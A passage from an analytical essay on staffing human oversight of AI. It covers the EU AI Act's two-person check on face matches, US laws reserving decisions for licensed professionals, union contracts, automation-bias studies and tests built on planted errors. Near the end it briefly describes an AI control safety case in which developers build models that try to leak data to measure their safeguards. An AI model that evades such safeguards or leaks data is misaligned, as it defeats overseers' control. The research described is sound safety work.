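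The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) settled the argument by keeping two people and having them verify the match separately, as Portugal wanted. But it exempted systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever the requirement is disproportionate under European or national law.

| Version | People who must confirm a match |
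|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Two |
| Portugal's suggestion, 2021 | Two, judging independently |
| French and Spanish suggestions, 2021 | One |
| Council's version, November 2022 | Two, separately, with an exemption for police, border and asylum work |
| Final Act | The same, and both must have the necessary competence, training and authority |

The exemption covers police and border guards, who can do the most harm with a wrong match because they can arrest people or turn them away. These agencies would also have had to hire the most checkers. The Council said it wanted to give police flexibility, but it offered no evidence that one checker is as accurate as two. Each country can decide whether to use the exemption, so the same software may need two checkers in one country and only one in another.

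The second person need not cost much. The two checkers can work for different organizations, and one can be the system's operator. If a check takes three minutes and the checker earns, say, €30 an hour, the second check costs €1.50 per match.

### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026. A week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the listed fields, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education and credit assessment. They apply from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The two-person rule applies from the earlier date.

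The regulation gives two reasons. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the Act. Both delays would have raised the cost of complying on time. Neither reason concerns whether oversight works, but the standards matter for staffing because a workload test is most likely to appear in them.

Two other provisions will weaken oversight for longer. If a company sells the first unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. A face-recognition product launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from the two-person rule until its maker significantly changed the design. The amendment also relaxed employers' duty to make sure that staff understand AI. They must now "support the development" of that understanding, but need not guarantee any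 particular level of it.

### American laws that require a licensed person

Several American states require members of a particular profession to make certain decisions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on August 1, 2025, requires qualified, licensed or certified professionals to deliver therapy. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing, record-keeping and analyzing anonymized data, according to Baker Botts' *Illinois Enacts First-in-the-Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy*. The state's licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000 (IDFPR, 2025).

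The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers started HB 1806, which the state senate passed 56 to 0, according to the chapter's *NASW-IL Initiative HB 1806 Passes IL Senate Unanimously* (2025). In *Governor Pritzker Signs Groundbreaking HB1806* (2025), the chapter said it was protecting clients, especially children, from unregulated chatbots. It also invited social workers to join because membership helps it seek laws that protect "the profession." The law serves both clients and the profession.

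In California, doctors sought a similar law on health insurance. SB 1120 requires a licensed physician, or another provider competent in the clinical issues, to make any decision that denies, delays or changes care based on medical necessity. The California State Assembly listed the California Medical Association as the bill's sponsor. The association represents about 50,000 physicians, and the bill had no opposition when it left the senate, according to the California State Senate. A doctor who supported it testified at a hearing in April 2024 (California Medical Association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere with* (2024)). The law took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *California’s “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI*.

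The association did not support all regulation of AI. In 2025 it led a coalition of health groups that defeated AB 1018, a much broader California bill on automated decisions. Unlike SB 1120, which put doctors in charge of insurers' software, AB 1018 would also have placed duties on health care providers.

Neither state law limits how many decisions one licensed person may approve. In 2023, before SB 1120, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine tests. By ProPublica's figures, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all the denials. At five minutes each, the denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

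California's wording gives a patient grounds to argue that a doctor who spends a second on a claim has not made the decision. Arizona's law is more explicit, requiring an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgment. The state medical association supported the law, which took effect in July 2026. But it still sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would have to infer from the insurer's records how carefully its doctors had worked.

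### What union contracts say about AI

Unions that bargained over AI from 2023 on mostly won rights to consent, notice or a say in how employers use it. Clauses that set staffing numbers are rarer, and the best examples come from film and television.

The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio cannot treat AI as a writer or make a writer use it, and must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material. These rules do not require the studio to hire anyone, but a separate clause sets a minimum size for the writers' room once a studio has ordered a series: three writers for a season of up to six episodes, five for seven to 12, and six for longer seasons, unless one person writes the whole season.

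The guild had asked for six to 12 writers, and the studios had at first refused to discuss any minimum. The final numbers came from a strike and were not presented as an estimate of how many writers a script needs. The staffing clause still limits how much studios can save with AI, because a studio that used software to produce first drafts would have to pay the five writers anyway.

The 2023 film and television contract of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, sets how many background actors on a production must work under union terms, and digital replicas do not count toward that number. On the West Coast the number rose to 25 for television and 85 for feature films. The contract also requires an actor's consent, and usually payment, before a producer makes or uses a digital replica. A producer who wants to use a wholly synthetic performer must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.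 In 2025 video game performers ended an 11-month strike with a contract that requires consent and disclosure for replicas but sets no headcount.

Nurses have relied on staffing ratios that are older than current AI. A California regulation has limited the number of patients per nurse since 2004. The limit is two in intensive care and five on general medical and surgical wards, even if monitoring software would let one nurse watch more. In late 2025 the California Nurses Association also reached an agreement with the University of California that, according to the union, gives nurses a central role in choosing and validating new technology, including AI.

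The limit of five patients per nurse was partly a compromise. Hospitals had proposed ten for general wards, while one union had proposed three and another four. In 2002, Linda Aiken and colleagues found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7 percent higher odds that a surgical patient would die within 30 days. This was good evidence for having fewer patients per nurse, but it did not show where to set the limit, so the state still had to choose between the proposals.

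The Communications Workers of America represents call-center staff at large telephone companies and workers at ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns. Under a clause negotiated in 2023, ZeniMax must notify the union when AI may affect members' work and must bargain over the effects if the union asks. The union had won a specific number of call-center jobs in 2016, before generative AI arrived, when Verizon agreed after a strike to add 1,300 on the East Coast.

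| Contract | What it says about AI | Does it fix a number of people? |
|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters, 2023 | Limits on use, and disclosure to writers | Yes, in a separate clause on writers' rooms |
| Film and television actors, 2023 | Consent, payment and notice | Yes, for background actors, and replicas do not count |
| Video game performers, 2025 | Consent and disclosure | No |
| University of California nurses, 2025 | A role in choosing and validating technology | State regulation sets patients per nurse |
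| ZeniMax workers, 2023 | Notice, and bargaining on request | No |

Consent and notice clauses protect people in ways that a headcount cannot. An actor with a guaranteed job, for example, may still object to a replica of her voice. But these clauses don't set how many people must supervise the software once everyone has consented, though a notice clause gives the union a chance to ask for a number later.

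### The ratios companies choose

Software developers already direct groups of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little help. No law or contract sets how many agents one developer may supervise.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. One person could supervise so many because a proof checker, a program that accepts only valid logical steps, verified the work, so the researcher did not need to read every line. Somebody still had to confirm that the theorem and its definitions, as written for the checker, meant what mathematicians mean by them.

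Ordinary software has no such complete check. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how one engineer supervised Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as it rewrote Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, in another programming language in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines.

The engineer cannot have reviewed the code in the usual way. A 2006 study of code reviews at Cisco, published by the software company SmartBear, found that reviewers miss many more defects when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. If the new version was about as long as the old one, reading it at that speed would take 1,070 hours, or 27 working weeks. Supervision on this scale means deciding what to test and investigating failures. This approach suits a rewrite because the old program shows how the new one should behave, but it would be much riskier for software without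 a predecessor.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer, backed by a team, drove most of GitHub's rewrite of the program that runs its Copilot agent and produced more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

If an engineer costs an illustrative $250,000 a year, the lead engineer's time and the AI bill come to about $193,000, whereas a team of six would have cost $2.25 million over 18 months. Ten more reviewers for the whole project would have raised the bill to about $920,000, still less than half the cost of the six-person team. A company that keeps only one supervisor could therefore spend some of the savings on more people if it thought they would catch enough errors.

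Users also loosen their supervision as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong.

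The number of AI agents would be a poor basis for a minimum staffing rule. An aircraft has a fixed number of seats, but a company can split one agent's work among ten or combine ten agents into one. Railroads got around rules on crew per train by running longer trains, and redefining an agent would be easier. A limit on how many decisions or lines of code each person approves in an hour would be harder to avoid.

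### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Many experiments have tested whether people catch a machine's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
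|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

The doctors were qualified and doing their own job, yet even the most experienced accepted many of the wrong suggestions. The experiment probably exaggerated the problem in one respect, because 30 percent of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and doctors who met that many errors in practice would learn to distrust the system.

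Training can matter more than having a person present. White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested the kind of check that the AI Act requires. Participants decided whether a person in a photo appeared in a list of possible matches that software had drawn from a passport database. With adult faces, they were wrong more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups. The Act is therefore right to demand competence and training. Two untrained checkers may protect people less than one trained examiner.

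Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. As AI improves, more reviewers will be checking systems that are better than they are, and their changes can make the results worse. A reviewer may still be worth having to catch rare disasters, which averages of this sort hardly measure.

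Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centers where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterward. The patients and the workload could have changed between the two periods, so the AI may not be the whole cause. If it is, a rule that requires a set number of reviewers will give less protection each year unless the reviewers keep practicing.

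### Volume and attention

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools, roughly as airport screeners search bags. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in 100 did. Reviewers are therefore more likely to miss any given mistake by an AI system that makes fewer of them.

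Large numbers of alerts have a similar effect. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care doctors' and nurses' acceptance of computer reminders dropped by 30 percent with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. The staff may have been right to ignore many of them, but people who get used to dismissing warnings could also dismiss an important one.

Paying reviewers to stay alert gets more expensive as the AI improves. Bastani and Cachon made this argument in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), and a simple version shows why. Suppose that a careful check costs the reviewer effort worth c, that the AI errs with probability q, and that the employer pays a bonus B for each error caught. The effort is worthwhile only if

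q × B > c.

If a check takes effort worth $1 and the AI errs once in 100 cases, the bonus for catching an error must exceed $100 to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. If the AI errs once in 10,000 cases, the bonus must exceed $10,000. An employer can instead insert deliberate errors and reward reviewers for catching those, so that reviewers encounter errors more often without the real work getting worse.

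### What a second reviewer adds

If each of two reviewers misses an error with probability p, the chance that both miss it is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p),

where ρ (rho) measures how closely their mistakes go together, from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for reviewers who always make the same mistakes. With p at 30 percent, two independent reviewers both miss 9 percent of errors. If ρ is 0.5 they miss 19.5 percent, and if it is 1 they miss 30 percent, so the second person adds nothing.

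Reviewers who see the same AI output are unlikely to be independent. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flights. The crews were as likely as the individuals to miss problems the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Portugal's demand for separate judgments in the AI Act was a sensible response to this danger, but it only partly helps, because both checkers still start from the machine's suggested match.

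A second person adds more when both people judge a case without a machine's suggestion. In most European breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Taylor and Potts (2008) combined earlier studies and estimated that two readers with a procedure for settling disagreements found 2 to 15 percent more cancers than one reader, and called back fewer women for further tests.

A Swedish trial then tested whether AI could replace the second reader for most women. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography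 screening...*. Radiologists using AI found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, though chance could explain that difference.

The reading workload fell by 44 percent in the interim results, nearly as much as if one reader had been removed from every mammogram outside the highest-risk group. The trial tested this change before hospitals adopted it widely. It did not show how much of the improvement came from the risk scores and how much from the marks on the images. The result comes from one software product in one country's screening program, so a hospital with different software or less experienced radiologists could do worse.

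The trial was feasible because cancers are more common than plane crashes. At a rate of about five cancers per 1,000 women, detecting a 25 percent difference takes around 57,000 women in each group, by the formula that gave 1.1 billion flights for airliners. This trial had about 53,000 women in each group.

### Whether evidence will set the numbers

The best argument for basing staffing levels on evidence is that human oversight of AI is much cheaper to test than a cockpit crew. An employer can plant errors in ordinary work and count how many its reviewers catch. If reviewers catch all of 59 planted errors, the employer can be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 95 percent of errors like those. It could repeat the test with twice the workload and find the point at which performance drops. The employer could then set staffing by what people can do, as in NuScale's simulator trials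 but with many more observations.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argued in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that making overseers aware of automation bias does not address its causes in design and working conditions, and that Europe's technical standards should refer to the research on it. Korbak and colleagues (2025) described in *A sketch of an AI control safety case* how a developer could justify its safeguards for an AI agent. A team would build models that try to leak data, and the developer would measure how often the safeguards stopped them. If human review were one of the safeguards, this test could show how much of it the developer needed.

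Planted errors resemble the mistakes that the tester thought of, so reviewers who catch every one may still miss a convincing false result from an AI system. Someone would also need the power to require the tests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could refuse NuScale a license, but few users of AI need anyone's permission to change how many people check its work.

The opposing argument starts from that freedom. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. Companies then have a growing incentive to use unchecked work, especially when someone else bears the harm. On this account, the number of overseers depends on liability and price, and falls wherever an unchecked mistake costs the company little.

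Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also expected market forces to matter but were more hopeful about the result. They predicted that a growing share of human work would consist of controlling AI, because poorly controlled systems would make too many errors to be good business, and they wanted regulation to reinforce this. Their prediction is most plausible when a company's mistakes harm the company itself, as when an AI agent breaks the company's software, and less plausible when they harm someone else, such as a rejected job applicant who may never learn of the mistake.

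Unions want the rules for human oversight of AI to be set through bargaining. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, published a "workers first" agenda on AI that called for stronger collective bargaining over the technology. The record so far suggests that organized groups can shape the rules. Doctors and social workers won laws that reserve decisions for their members, screenwriters won minimum staffing by striking, and European governments exempted their own police and border agencies from the rule of two.

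Bargaining can reach only a small part of the work that AI is changing. About 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and software engineers, who supervise the most agents, rarely do. The state laws that some professions won specify who must make a decision but let the insurer or clinic set the pace. In most office work, the employer therefore chooses the number of reviewers. It will have evidence about what they miss only if it plants errors in the work they check, either by choice or because a regulator, an insurer or a court requires it.
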